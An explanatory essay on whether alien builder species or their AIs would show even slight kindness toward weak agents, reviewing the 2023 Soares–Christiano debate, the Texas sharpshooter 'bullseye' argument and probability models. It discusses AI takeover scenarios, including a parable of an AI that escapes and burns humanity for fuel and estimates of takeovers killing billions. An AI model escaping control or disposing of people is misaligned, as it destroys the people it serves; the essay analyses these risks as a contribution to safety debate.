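# Would other evolved species that build AI share something like kindness? The bullseye argument and the even-odds reply

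## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Writers on advanced AI disagree about how common kindness would be among intelligent beings. Some expect that any species clever enough to build powerful AI, or at least the AI it builds, would have some concern for creatures at its mercy. Others think human concern for the weak came from a long series of accidents and see little reason to expect it elsewhere. Much of the argument goes back to an online exchange in 2023 between Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Both organisations study how to keep AI systems from harming people.

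In an invented case, a species lives in the cold seas of a distant planet. Its members spawn thousands of eggs and never tend them, live alone for most of the year, and have nothing like a family or a village. Over a long history they have still pooled their knowledge and built machines, and they are about to switch on an AI more capable than all of them together. Some of them ask whether the AI will spare them.

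Suppose the sea-dwellers themselves came across a weaker species, such as humans, and had nothing to gain from its survival. Would they leave it room to live? This is one case of the species question, which is whether a typical builder species would have at least a tiny degree of kindness. A builder species is an evolved species, human or alien, that is about to build AI more capable than itself. The machine question is whether that AI would have at least a tiny degree of kindness towards its makers. A third and far more demanding question is whether the sea-dwellers or their AI would go on to create a future that is good for many kinds of minds, including very strange ones. This ideal is called cosmopolitan value.

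The answers can differ because evolution shaped the sea-dwellers, while the sea-dwellers shaped their AI by whatever engineering they had. A kind species could therefore build an indifferent machine. Christiano complained in 2023 that he could not tell whether his opponents thought kindness was rare among aliens, or common among aliens and rare among AIs. He understood Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, to put the chance of kind aliens at perhaps 5% and the chance of kind machine-learning systems at about zero. One reader of the exchange came away with a higher estimate for aliens but still thought kind AI was unlikely.

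### Kindness and its degrees

Christiano used "kindness" in a narrow sense, and admitted that it was not a great word for it. An agent is kind in this sense if it gives some weight to what existing weak agents want, as an end in itself. A weak agent has preferences but no power to reward or punish whoever decides its fate. So a trader who treats customers well to get repeat business is not showing kindness, and neither is a ruler who treats subjects well for fear of revolt. Liking the look of something does not count either. Someone who only enjoyed the sight of cows might do better to replace them with improved cow-shaped objects, while a kind person cares a little whether the actual cows get what they want. Soares preferred the made-up word "pseudokindness" because the ordinary word has too many other associations.

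Kindness in this sense is compatible with a good deal of killing. Humans kill cows when doing so helps them with something else, and slight kindness implies only that they would not do it for arbitrarily trivial reasons. Christiano also set aside spite, the possibility that an AI might care what happens to humans and want something horrible for them. He was disputing the claim that AI would care so little either way that it would use people for their atoms.

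The degree of an agent's kindness is the share of its resources that it would spend on what weak agents want. Christiano worked with two thresholds. Humans, he thought, would collectively devote much more than one millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would fall below one trillionth, a level a million times lower. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post from shortly before the main exchange, he put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year for the whole species. On the same scale a millionth comes to about $100 million a year, which is small change for a world economy. (Soares doubted that humans pass even this test. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, he wrote, but not if the same $5 could set the fish on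 a path to growing up and learning the meaning of friendship.)

Fractions this small matter because a species needs very little. People usually imagine a very advanced AI surrounding its star with a Dyson shell, a swarm of collectors that captures nearly all the light. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), calculated that leaving a gap in the shell so that sunlight still reaches Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that controlled only the Sun and had a degree of kindness of one millionth could spare about 2,200 times that much. At one trillionth, it would need about 450 stars like the Sun to spare enough, and our galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars.

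Bare survival takes even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all living people together need roughly 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky also noted. A trillionth of the Sun's output is several hundred times that. Keeping people alive under a darkened sky still falls well short of leaving them alone. Christiano granted that at a trillionth it matters a great deal whether the AI lets people live on or merely stores a record of their brains, but he saw no need for anyone to die at a billionth.

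Christiano also estimated how much an AI would lose by sparing humans. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources in the long run. Even a faint preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh a gain that small. This reasoning applies best to an AI that has already taken over. He thought that AIs fighting each other, or still taking over, might kill a great many people for a few days' advantage.

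Yudkowsky made the calculation to show that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because it would lose little by doing so. Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77, yet he will not give a stranger $77 merely because he would hardly miss it. An AI with exactly zero kindness has no reason to leave the gap in the shell if doing so loses it any energy. Soares added that such an AI could take both the Sun's energy and the energy in Earth's living things, and that it would have a reason to get rid of people who might build a rival. The question is therefore whether the AI's degree of kindness is zero or merely tiny, and the small amount of energy involved cannot settle that.

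### Cosmopolitan value

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Cosmopolitan value*, last edited in 2017, describes the cosmopolitan outlook partly as a lesson from history. People have often met strangers, found their ways repugnant or baffling, and later come to see that the strangers had good things of their own. A cosmopolitan accepts in advance that this will happen again. An alien civilisation may look worthless at first but turn out to be worth as much as ours to someone who understood it.

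Cosmopolitanism does not require approval of every possible future. Yudkowsky gave the standard example of a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. He predicted that cosmopolitans who understood such a universe would be as horrified as he was, since nobody in it would be enjoying anything. He suggested more generally that agents with randomly chosen goals would realise less than a tiny fraction of the value the reachable universe could hold, even on the most broad-minded accounting. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the point in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and that such a mind with absolute power would leave no room for any other civilisation in its region of space.

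Kindness requires much less than cosmopolitan value does. Suppose the sea-dwellers' AI leaves their ocean in sunlight but turns ten thousand other stars into machinery that no conscious being enjoys. The AI has been kind, but the future is still nearly worthless by cosmopolitan standards. Conversely, an AI that wanted the universe full of flourishing minds might decide that the sea-dwellers' minds were mediocre and use their matter for something happier. That future could be good by cosmopolitan standards, but the sea-dwellers would be dead. So an argument that AI is unlikely to produce cosmopolitan value does not show that it is unlikely to be kind, and we can infer almost nothing about how good the wider future would be from evidence that an AI would be a little kind.

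### Orthogonality, path dependence and extrapolated volition

If the orthogonality thesis is right, the sea-dwellers cannot infer how their AI will treat them from its intelligence. The thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put forward with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. It uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes as sophisticated means-end reasoning, or skill at working out how to get what one already wants. A reader who includes wisdom or benevolence in the meaning of "intelligent" will reject the thesis, but only because they use the word differently. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality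 are independent. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how often each one occurs. Someone can accept it and still think that most builder species turn out kind because of something in the way evolution works, but they cannot conclude this from the species' intelligence alone.

A value is path-dependent when its content depends on accidents of the history that produced it. Few people would expect the sea-dwellers to share our taste for ice cream, for example. Much of the dispute is about whether kindness is also path-dependent. According to *Niceness is unnatural*, human compassion was only a correlate of reproductive success, so evolution could probably have arrived at something similar in many ways, and the human version is full of particular detail. A very different mind that filled in the details differently would likely end up far from anything humans would recognise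 as niceness. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) took the contrary view of human values in general, arguing in the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that they are not arbitrary but come straightforwardly from strong selection under Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they press against their resources. If every evolved species has been through that competition, some values might well recur. This does not show that kindness would be among them, since the same competition also produced insects whose larvae eat living hosts from the inside. Path dependence is the main premise of the bullseye argument, which is that another history is unlikely to hit a target drawn around the place where ours happened to land.

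Extrapolated volition is what an agent would want after learning more and reflecting for longer. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same online supplement, describes it as what people would be trying to do if they were wiser, knew more and were more who they wished to be. It matters here because "what weak agents want" is ambiguous. An AI could grant the sea-dwellers' wishes as they stand, in which case a single reckless wish might kill them all. It could instead serve the wishes they would have on reflection, which means forming a view about how they ought to grow up. Soares asked whether an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences should let it age. He thought there were so many ways to care about someone's preferences that an AI would probably end up with one that humans could not accept. Christiano thought this overstated the difficulty. He argued that someone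 who is trying to help and sees that the creatures hate the proposed help can try something else, and that respect for their autonomy should be enough to avoid killing them.

Reflection could also change the powerful agent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suspected that after enough thought he would stop giving special weight to beings just because they were already alive, and he expected an AI's notion of kindness to shift at least as unpredictably. Christiano doubted that reflection would make humans lose nearly all their concern for existing creatures. If Habryka is right, a species or an AI could start out kind and lose the trait by thinking, so whether it counts as kind could depend on when in its development the question is asked.

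### The exchange of 2023

Soares published "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" on LessWrong in 2023 because he was tired of being misunderstood. When he argued that people need to give AI the right values, listeners took him for a human chauvinist who opposed strange minds having strange fun. He replied that he would count a future full of such minds as a win, but did not expect one. He argued that cosmopolitan values are part of human values and are not universally compelling. People can hope that an ant queen gets what she wants, but their goodwill does not make her care about them.

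He made the case mostly through parables. In one, which Yudkowsky and Soares later reprinted, AI engineers reassure each other that their system will have complex values and so will make a complex future. The system escapes, burns humanity and any young alien civilisations it meets for fuel, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are complex in the technical sense, because no two puppets say the same thing, but they have no audience. The parable illustrates how a future can be complex without being valuable. It is not evidence of how often an AI would turn out like this, and Soares wrote in the post that he was stating a position without arguing for it at length.

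Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has publicly asked whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced humanity. Soares suspected that Sutton and others quietly assume that a smart AI will have broad and inclusive values. Christiano thought Soares had misread them. He argued that someone can expect AIs to want quite different things from humans and still think it wrong to keep them in permanent servitude so that human wishes prevail, much as we would object if our positions were reversed.

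Christiano mainly objected to the suggestion, which he saw in this post and more openly in Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI would have no kindness at all. He accepted that AI would not have cosmopolitan values by default, and called this an important step in explaining why handing the universe to AI would be such a weighty decision. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Soares conceded in return that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on existing weak agents, in precisely the right way, living humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would spend those resources in precisely the right way.

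*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a September 2024 forum post that gathered the main contributions, still described the dispute as unresolved. Two arguments from the 2023 discussion have kept it open. Christiano answered the bullseye argument by pointing out that every species about to build AI has reason to ask whether its AI will be kind to it, so humans did not choose the question to suit themselves. Another participant took this to mean that someone who doesn't know the answer might start at 50%.

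## The bullseye argument against shared values

The bullseye argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a species ends up valuing depends on many accidents in its history, most of which could have gone another way.
2. People picked out the value in question by looking at where human history ended.
3. Nothing apart from those accidents steers other histories towards the same value.
4. So another species is unlikely to end up with it.

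In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argued that human niceness depended partly on accidents of evolutionary history. Niceness presumably helped our ancestors win trust and allies, but a creature could also win trust by building up a long record of honesty, having a mind that others can easily read, or merging with its allies. Even a species that did come to care about its partners' aims could, depending on its history, differ from us in how far it adopts those aims, how long its patience lasts, what kinds of cheating it notices and how it guards against fakers.

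Soares also gave an example of how people go wrong when they generalise from the only case they know. Someone who knew a lot about biology and nothing about engines might expect every powerful machine to be soft, and most of them to be tasty when cooked long enough. Horses were once the best vehicles, and horses are edible. But a vehicle doesn't need to be edible to work, and the vehicles engineers built from metal and fuel weren't. Soares thinks people who expect niceness in other minds are making a similar mistake.

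### The Texas sharpshooter

The argument takes its name from an old story. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers traced it to a book that the logician John Venn published in 1866. A man showed people a small chalk target on a door, with a bullet hole through its centre, and said he had fired the shot from a hundred yards with an old fowling piece. He had, but he had aimed only at the barn door and chalked the target around the hole afterwards. In later versions the man is a Texan, and according to Fallacy Files' *The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy*, the epidemiologist Seymour Grufferman coined the phrase "Texas sharpshooter effect". Epidemiologists regularly hear from people who fear that their town has had too many cancers. Even if cancers occurred at random, some would cluster by chance, and a line drawn around the cluster afterwards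 would make the area inside it look dangerous.

Suppose the chalk circle covers a thousandth of the door. A poor shot who can only just hit the door has one chance in a thousand of hitting the circle, while an expert might hit it nine times in ten. If the circle was there first, a hit is 900 times as likely from the expert, so it is strong evidence of skill. If the man drew the circle afterwards, the hole would be in the middle whoever fired, so the spectators have learned nothing about his aim.

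The same mistake is easy to make about values. Humans find it remarkable that history produced their values, and conclude that histories must tend to produce them. Any other species could reason the same way about its own habits. Christiano, who rejects the argument in the case of kindness, fairly described the worry that every evolved creature might decide its own idiosyncrasies are common when none of them are.

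Wagenmakers distinguishes this from a trick that Cicero described in 44 BC. An archer who shoots at a fixed mark all day will hit it now and then, and can show off the hits and ignore the misses. Cicero's archer needs many arrows, whereas the sharpshooter needs only one bullet. We know of one history that led to a species capable of building advanced AI, so our position is closer to that of Venn's spectators.

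The story shows that hitting a target drawn afterwards is no evidence of aim, but it doesn't show that the next shot will miss. If the man had chalked his circle around nine tenths of the door, he would still have been cheating, but his next shot at the door would probably have landed inside it. So the bullseye argument also needs the premise that the target is small compared with the area where the shots might land. People often take this for granted because a description copied from a single case tends to include that case's details. For example, describing human humour by listing what makes humans laugh sets a very small target.

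### Privileging the hypothesis

Yudkowsky described a related mistake in *Privileging the Hypothesis*. Police in a town of a million people are investigating a stabbing with no witnesses and no fingerprints. One detective admits that they have no idea who did it, then suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, since it could have been him. Without evidence, Mortimer's chance of being the murderer is about one in a million, the same as anyone else's. Even if the detective never calls him guilty, it is unjust to single him out as a suspect when no evidence points to him.

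New evidence makes the harm worse. In Yudkowsky's example, three detectives each name a personal enemy as a suspect, and the suspects have brown, black and blonde hair. A witness then reports that the person leaving the alley had brown hair, and the police conclude that it was Mortimer, the brown-haired suspect. If half the town has brown hair, the report raises the chance that it was Mortimer from one in a million to one in 500,000. The report looks decisive only because the police are comparing him with the other two suspects instead of the whole town.

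Yudkowsky also quantified the evidence that the detective skipped. In his example, one of a billion boxes contains a diamond, and each bit of evidence from a detector halves the number of candidates. It takes about 27 bits to narrow a billion boxes to ten or so, and only four more to have better than even odds of picking the right one. A person who puts a box on the short list for no reason is treating it as if they had those first 27 bits of evidence.

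He thought a common version of this mistake starts from real uncertainty about something else. For example, a creationist hears that biologists disagree about some point of evolutionary theory and concludes that intelligent design may be right. But the biologists are unsure which natural explanation is correct, and that doubt doesn't support intelligent design. Likewise, we don't know what the sea-dwellers eat, but there are an enormous number of possible foods, so we should assign very little probability to ice cream.

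The sharpshooter's neighbours read too much into a real bullet hole, whereas the detective has no evidence about Mortimer and still singles him out from a million possible suspects. The neighbours could test the sharpshooter by asking him to hit the same circle again. The detective's colleagues would instead have to ask what made him think of Mortimer and how many other people fit the facts equally well.

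Someone who argues that aliens would be kind could make either mistake. "Humans turned out kind, so intelligent species generally do" is the sharpshooter's mistake. "We know nothing about aliens, so they may well be kind" is the detective's mistake if kindness is one narrow possibility among a vast number. Defenders of the bullseye argument sometimes switch between the two charges, but a good answer to one may not answer the other.

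### Ice cream and bear fat

A taste for ice cream is the usual example of a value that another species would not share. According to one participant in the 2023 exchange, the bullseye argument does establish that the probability of random aliens eating ice cream is not 50%, however little we know about them.

Yudkowsky has used a more detailed version, first in a tweet and then with Soares in their 2025 book. In it, alien scientists study our ancestors before ice cream exists. They know that people who sought out energy-rich food left more descendants and that human bodies need salt. So they predict that humans will love something fatty, sweet and salty, such as raw bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. But supermarkets sell ice cream instead. Yudkowsky wanted to show that even an observer who knows how a mind was trained may be unable to predict what it will want.

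In 2025 a blogger tested the aliens' prediction by serving bear fat with honey and salt to other writers at a blogging event. He used rendered fat instead of raw to avoid parasites. He gave it 6 or 7 out of 10 and went back for more. About ten people came to try it, and six filled in a survey scoring both the bear fat and ice cream in general. Both averaged 8.5. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equally.

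This is very thin evidence about human tastes, as the blogger said. The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, the snack was a novelty, and they were comparing it with their memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky suspected that some of his readers were so keen to prove him wrong that they had talked themselves into liking it. He asked why nobody was betting on selling it if a third of the people who try it like it better than ice cream. Others replied that bears are very hard to farm.

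Even so, the tasting separates two predictions that were combined in the original example. The aliens seem to have predicted quite well what kind of food humans would enjoy, but they would have failed to predict which food of that kind humans would produce by the ton. The blogger concluded much the same, and thought Yudkowsky's argument kept some of its force because what people mass-produce matters too.

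Some readers thought that more careful aliens could have come closer. Herd animals are easier to keep than bears, and plants yield more sugar than bees yield honey, so an observer who understood farming would expect cream and plant sugar. One reader added that large quantities of pure rendered fat make people feel sick, whereas the fat in cream is dispersed in water and is easier to digest. But he admitted that getting from cream and sugar to ice cream was harder, and another reader pointed out that all of this is much easier for someone who already knows the answer. Milkshakes, gelato and frozen yogurt are popular too, so an observer who can count any of them as a hit has a far better chance than one who must name ice cream.

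Readers also mentioned lard with honey and chestnuts in the Alps, bread with sour cream and sugar in Chechnya, and akutaq, a whipped-fat treat from the Arctic. Quite different societies have arrived at similar rich foods, but this is weak evidence about other planets because the people in all these societies are humans with much the same tongues and stomachs.

A critic of Yudkowsky raised a different objection. People come to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, so anyone who could watch a person's meals and reactions could easily predict that the person would like it. This is true, and it shows that whether a taste is predictable depends on what information the predictor has. The aliens know about human evolution but not about human meals. We know even less about the sea-dwellers, since we know neither their evolutionary history nor what they eat.

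Some predictions about other evolved species are still fairly safe. Whatever their history, they need energy, and ancestors who were indifferent to food would have left few descendants. Selection therefore favours wanting food that their bodies can use, so the bullseye argument's premise that nothing steers other histories towards the same target is false when the target is that broad. A guess that they like fat and sugar is riskier, because their chemistry may be different, and there is no reason to expect them to like vanilla ice cream.

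### How the size of the target changes the odds

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the target. Suppose a species' values depend on ten independent branch points in its history, each with an even chance of going as it did for humans. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely histories, and ours is one of them.

If a value requires all ten branch points to turn out as they did in our history, only one of the 1,024 possible histories produces it, a probability of about 0.1%. If it requires any three or more to match, the probability is about 95%. One history has no matches, 10 have exactly one and 45 have exactly two, so 56 histories fail to produce the value and the other 968 produce it. Other requirements can give probabilities in between.

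| Branch points that must go as ours did | Histories that qualify, out of 1,024 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 | 0.1% |
| Eight or more | 56 | 5.5% |
| Five or more | 638 | 62% |
| Three or more | 968 | 95% |
| One or more | 1,023 | 99.9% |

In every row, chance alone settles each branch, and any particular path, including ours, has a probability of one in 1,024. The rows differ only in how many paths count as hits. Path dependence therefore makes another species very unlikely to hit a small target, but not a large one. Someone who shows that human values came from a long series of accidents must still show that the value in question needed most of them.

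If the list grows to twenty branch points with even odds, the chance that all of them turn out as ours did drops to about one in a million, while the chance that at least three do rises to 99.98%. A longer list of accidents can therefore support either side, depending on how many of them the value requires.

The result also depends on the assumption of even odds at each branch point. If each branch point has only a one-in-ten chance of going as ours did, the probability that at least three of the ten do falls from 95% to 7%. Yudkowsky's rough figure of 5% for kind aliens could come from a model in which kindness needs eight of ten even-odds accidents, or from one in which it needs three of ten fairly rare ones. He proposed neither model, and many others would also give his number. Each depends on facts about human history that nobody has measured.

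### Christiano's averaging reply

Yudkowsky has explained human kindness with a list of contingent features of our past, about ten by Christiano's count, and inferred from the length of the list that aliens would probably not develop in a similar way. Christiano thought a long list was evidence for the opposite conclusion. If many separate things each made humans a little kinder, other species' histories probably include a number of things that did the same for them. Their list would be different, and they might end up more or less kind than humans, but it would be odd if they ended up with no kindness at all.

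He also wrote that when many factors add up, listing more of them tends to reduce the variance of kindness across species, which measures how widely it is spread around its average. Suppose one accident decides everything, giving half of all species ten units of kindness and the other half none. The average is five, but no species is near it, and a kind species that assumed others were like itself would be wrong half the time. If the ten units are instead split among ten independent accidents, each with even odds and worth one unit, the average is still five, but the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, falls from 5 to about 1.6. Only one species in 1,024 then has no kindness.

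The variance goes up, however, if each new factor adds to the total instead of taking a share of it. For *n* independent factors, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total has mean *n*μ and standard deviation σ√*n*. The spread still shrinks relative to the mean, since the ratio of the two is σ/(μ√*n*). This ratio is the relevant measure because Christiano wanted to know how likely a species is to have almost none of something that the average species has a lot of.

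Humans may well be unusually kind on this view. Anyone explaining why humans are kind will list the accidents that favoured kindness, so the list is chosen after the outcome is known. Christiano allowed for this, and added that one could easily think of ten more candidates. In the model above, a species for which all ten accidents favoured kindness would have twice the average amount of it. But if the average species has half as much kindness as humans do, it still easily passes a threshold of one millionth or one trillionth of its resources.

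A more serious gap is that a list of things that made humans kind leaves out whatever made us less kind. Suppose each of ten accidents is equally likely to add or remove a unit of kindness. The average total is then zero, and only 386 of the 1,024 possible histories, or about 38%, end with a positive total. Christiano's reply works only if the factors tend to add more kindness than they remove. Even 38% is far above the near-zero figures he was arguing against, though a small positive total may not survive as real concern for anyone.

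He made the point more strongly elsewhere in the same comment, writing that nobody who has just listed five independent plausible mechanisms for producing kindness can then call it "super weird". This is right if each mechanism is enough by itself. If each of the five has an even chance of operating in a given species, at least one operates in 31 species out of 32. If each has only a one in ten chance, at least one still operates in 41% of species.

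The reply fails if kindness requires all of the factors together. If it requires ten independent factors, each with an even chance of occurring, only one species in 1,024 would have it, and each additional factor would halve that fraction. Soares's account of niceness is closer to this version, since it makes so much depend on the details. Christiano said that the factors on Yudkowsky's list did not look like parts of a special combination and seemed to contribute separately. He also said he had no idea how Yudkowsky could know the distribution of kindness across species precisely enough to be confident about it.

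We cannot tell from a list of factors whether they add or multiply. One way to check would be to remove a factor and see whether kindness disappears. Yudkowsky's list, as Christiano summarised it, includes religion, and many people without religion care about strangers and animals. This suggests that a person can be kind without being religious, but it is a poor test of whether a species needs religion to become kind, because those people grew up in societies shaped partly by centuries of religion.

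The averaging also fails if the factors are correlated. If all ten accidents that made humans kind could only happen to animals that live in groups, the solitary sea-dwellers would miss all of them. Suppose that half of all builder species live in groups, and that each accident has an independent 50% chance of happening to a species that does. A builder species then has a 47% chance of getting three or more of them, instead of 95%. If only one builder species in twenty lives in groups, the chance is just under 5%, and adding more accidents of the same kind could not raise it above 5%.

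## Whether kindness is an arbitrary target

People who call kindness an arbitrary target may mean that humans chose it because they happen to be kind, or that it is so small that another species or its AI would need a lot of luck to hit it. A target can have one of these faults without the other. The winning number in a lottery is a tiny target, but the winner did not choose it. If a man shoots at a barn and then draws a circle around most of the door, he has chosen the target to fit his shot, but the target is large. The objection that humans chose kindness to suit themselves is fairly weak, but it is much harder to judge how small a target kindness is.

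### Who chose the question

Christiano replied to the bullseye argument that kindness is not an arbitrary target. He agreed that we shouldn't conclude that AI will probably like art because humans do, since people would never have asked about art if humans had none. But he argued that every evolved species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether it will kill its makers or be kind to them. "So we're all asking the same question," he wrote. In a follow-up, he called it a "civilization-independent question" and added that nobody had picked out kindness as something humans are notable for.

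Soares guessed that Christiano thought human-style caring was especially simple or natural, so that many kinds of mind would arrive at it. Eric Zhang, another participant in the exchange, read the reply differently. On his reading, kindness escapes the objection that rules out ice cream, because every evolved species that builds AI faces the same problem and no accident of history singled it out. Zhang said that this was more the point than any claim that kindness is a simple idea. (He then gave kindness a starting probability of 50%, a step that needs an argument of its own.)

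On Zhang's reading, even a complicated sort of kindness could be fair to ask about, and its complexity would affect only how likely the answer is to be yes. If Christiano's reply instead depended on kindness being simple, showing that kindness is complicated would refute it.

We can test whether all species that build AI would share a question by imagining a species that lacks the thing it asks about, and considering whether its members would still have a reason to ask. Art fails this test, because sea-dwellers who had never made a picture or a tune would not wonder whether their AI will make any. They may instead wonder about some practice that means nothing to us. Humour fails for the same reason. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares described the hope that an AI might not share human tastes in art or humour and yet have broad virtues that lead it to cooperate with us. People with this hope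 already accept that art and humour are specific to our species, but they disagree with Soares about whether the virtues are too.

Friendship is not much better placed, since the solitary sea-dwellers may have nothing that answers to the word.

Survival is a far less arbitrary target. Whatever else the members of a species want, they will get very little of it if their AI kills them all. Species could still differ in what kind of survival they care about. An animal that dies soon after it spawns may care less about its own life than about whether its eggs hatch, so it would want the AI to let the species continue. But it is hard to think of an AI-building species with no stake in whether its AI lets it survive.

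As a value that other species might share, being left alone falls somewhere between friendship and survival. Solitary animals might value it more than humans do, while a species whose members routinely merge into larger bodies might not understand why anyone would want it. Even people who like their privacy want an ambulance crew to help them if they collapse.

Kindness in Christiano's narrow sense passes the test more easily than any of these because it names none of them. It means giving weight to what weak agents want, whatever that happens to be. Any being with preferences has a stake in whether something much more powerful gives them weight. (Whether a species with no kindness of its own would think to ask about kindness, and not only about survival, is a harder matter.)

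A critic could object that the species want different things from an AI and only call them by the same name. An AI that is kind to its human makers keeps the air breathable and the land dry, while one that is kind to the sea-dwellers who made it keeps the water cold. On this view, each species is still defining the target around its own needs.

A relation can be the same even when the things it relates are different. Gulls feed their chicks fish, and pigeons feed theirs a milky fluid from the throat, but biologists can still count both as birds that feed their young. Similarly, we can ask how often a powerful agent gives weight to what the weak agents around it want, even if they want cold water in one place and dry land in another.

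The objection does give us a reason to leave fondness for a particular species out of the count. A human-made AI might become fond of humans in particular, much as a collector is fond of a certain kind of beetle. That would benefit humans but not the sea-dwellers, who would need an AI with a separate fondness for them. A human taste for helping the weak would be no evidence that they would get one. Christiano avoided this problem by defining kindness as concern for whatever weak agents exist.

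A more damaging objection is that a yes may be unlikely even when everyone asks the same question. In Yudkowsky's example of the stabbing, any of the town's million people might ask whether the police will arrest them. Each person is asking about the same relation to the police, and nobody devised the question to fit Mortimer Snodgrass. If the police arrest one person, the answer is no for the other 999,999.

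So Christiano's reply removes one reason for thinking kindness is rare, but it does not give a reason for thinking it is common. He relied on the human example for that. The reply still matters because the sharpshooter charge, if correct, would have made the human example worthless as evidence, regardless of what it showed.

The word "kindness" can also bring in human details. Any species could ask whether a powerful mind would spare it, but people who say "kindness" often mean something more specific, in which the powerful party respects the weak, doesn't take their every word literally, and lets them grow up. Soares suspected that much of his disagreement with Christiano was about this difference. He could see why someone might think it simple or natural for a mind to grant weak agents' wishes within a budget, but he was much more sceptical that a mind would do right by them in a way that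 humans find intuitively reasonable. On this view, most minds that would spare us still wouldn't treat us well.

### How many ways there are to care

Two AIs can both give weight to what people want and still act differently, because they may have different ways of deciding what people want. Suppose a smoker says he wants to quit but buys a packet every morning. An AI that goes by what he says would take the cigarettes away, while one that goes by what he does would have them delivered. An AI that tries to work out what he would want if he were wiser and better informed might do something he has never thought of.

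Soares listed these versions and others, including one that serves people's half-formed views of what they want. He accepted that a very capable AI could work out which version humans would call correct, but doubted that it would want that version over the others. He argued that the way of caring about our preferences that would satisfy us on reflection starts to look like a narrow target once people see how many other ways there are.

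Soares thought some of the other ways would be disastrous. If an AI simply granted wishes, only the most careful and conscientious people might stay alive and well. He compared the rest of us to teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

His baby example shows how an AI could do harm without granting any reckless wishes. A baby wants milk, warmth and someone to hold it. It has no wish to go to school or become an adult. An AI that satisfied these preferences perfectly could keep the baby as it is forever, and the baby would never complain. Parents frustrate many of a baby's wishes because they care about the person it will become, but that person does not exist yet, so has no wishes to consult.

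Another risk is that the helper will reshape the creatures it helps. Soares imagined humans meeting a young alien civilisation. They could fulfil its desires, leave it alone to mature, or influence how it develops. He guessed that they would influence it by teaching the aliens the meaning of friendship, so he denied that humans have even a millionth of kindness in Christiano's sense. He considered the reply that people with plenty of resources could make two copies of the civilisation, fulfil the desires of one and teach the other, but he doubted that they would.

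Soares disputed the idea that any agent with a little kindness would spare a share as small as a millionth, because an agent can easily end up spending nothing on something it likes if there is a similar option it likes better. In the fish example, if he thinks every dollar that could satisfy a fish would do more good by improving the fish, he spends nothing on satisfying fish, however many dollars he has.

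A 2025 forum discussion, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, distinguishes agents that will give a fixed share of their wealth to a cause, such as a billionth, however rich they are, from agents that will give only up to a fixed amount. Suppose someone would pay at most $10 to save a pond, and saving it costs a millionth of her wealth. If she has $1,000, she pays a tenth of a cent. If she has a trillion dollars, the price is $1 million and she lets the pond go. An AI that could reach billions of galaxies would be in the trillionaire's position, because sparing Earth would take a minute share of its resources, but that share could amount to a great many stars.

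One participant in that discussion thought that measuring kindness in shares suits humans fairly well, as well as an agent that works like a parliament with many members, but is a bad fit for a typical system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. If so, the measure is more useful for comparing species than for judging machines. A species that builds AI is a population, and some of its members may be kind even if most are not. If one member in a million cares about the weak and controls an average share of the wealth, the species has a degree of kindness of up to a millionth, even if no member has divided loyalties.

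Soares thought that most ways to care would not preserve humanity if a mind pursued them to the extreme, and he suspected that people would simply end up dead. He had not tried to quantify his confidence and was not sure he would put it above 90%.

The argument depends on what fraction of the agents that care about the weak do so in a way that would let the weak survive, and nobody knows how to measure it. Suppose half of all powerful agents care about the weak in some way. If 1% of those agents care in a way we would survive, the chance of meeting one is 0.5%. If 90% do, the chance is 45%. A long list of ways to care doesn't show which figure is closer, because we would also need to know how common each way is and whether people would survive it. For example, the three AIs in the smoker's case treat him quite differently, but none of them has a reason to kill him.

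### Whether helpers stop when the helped object

Christiano thought Soares had a misleading idea of which targets are narrow. A helper who sees that its help is unwelcome can try something else, so it does not need to start with precisely the right form of care. He allowed that some utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, might, at least if acting without reflection, help a species in a way its members considered as bad as murder. But he considered this an unusual feature of utilitarians. He thought most people would consult the creatures they were trying to help, notice that they did not want to die, and not kill them.

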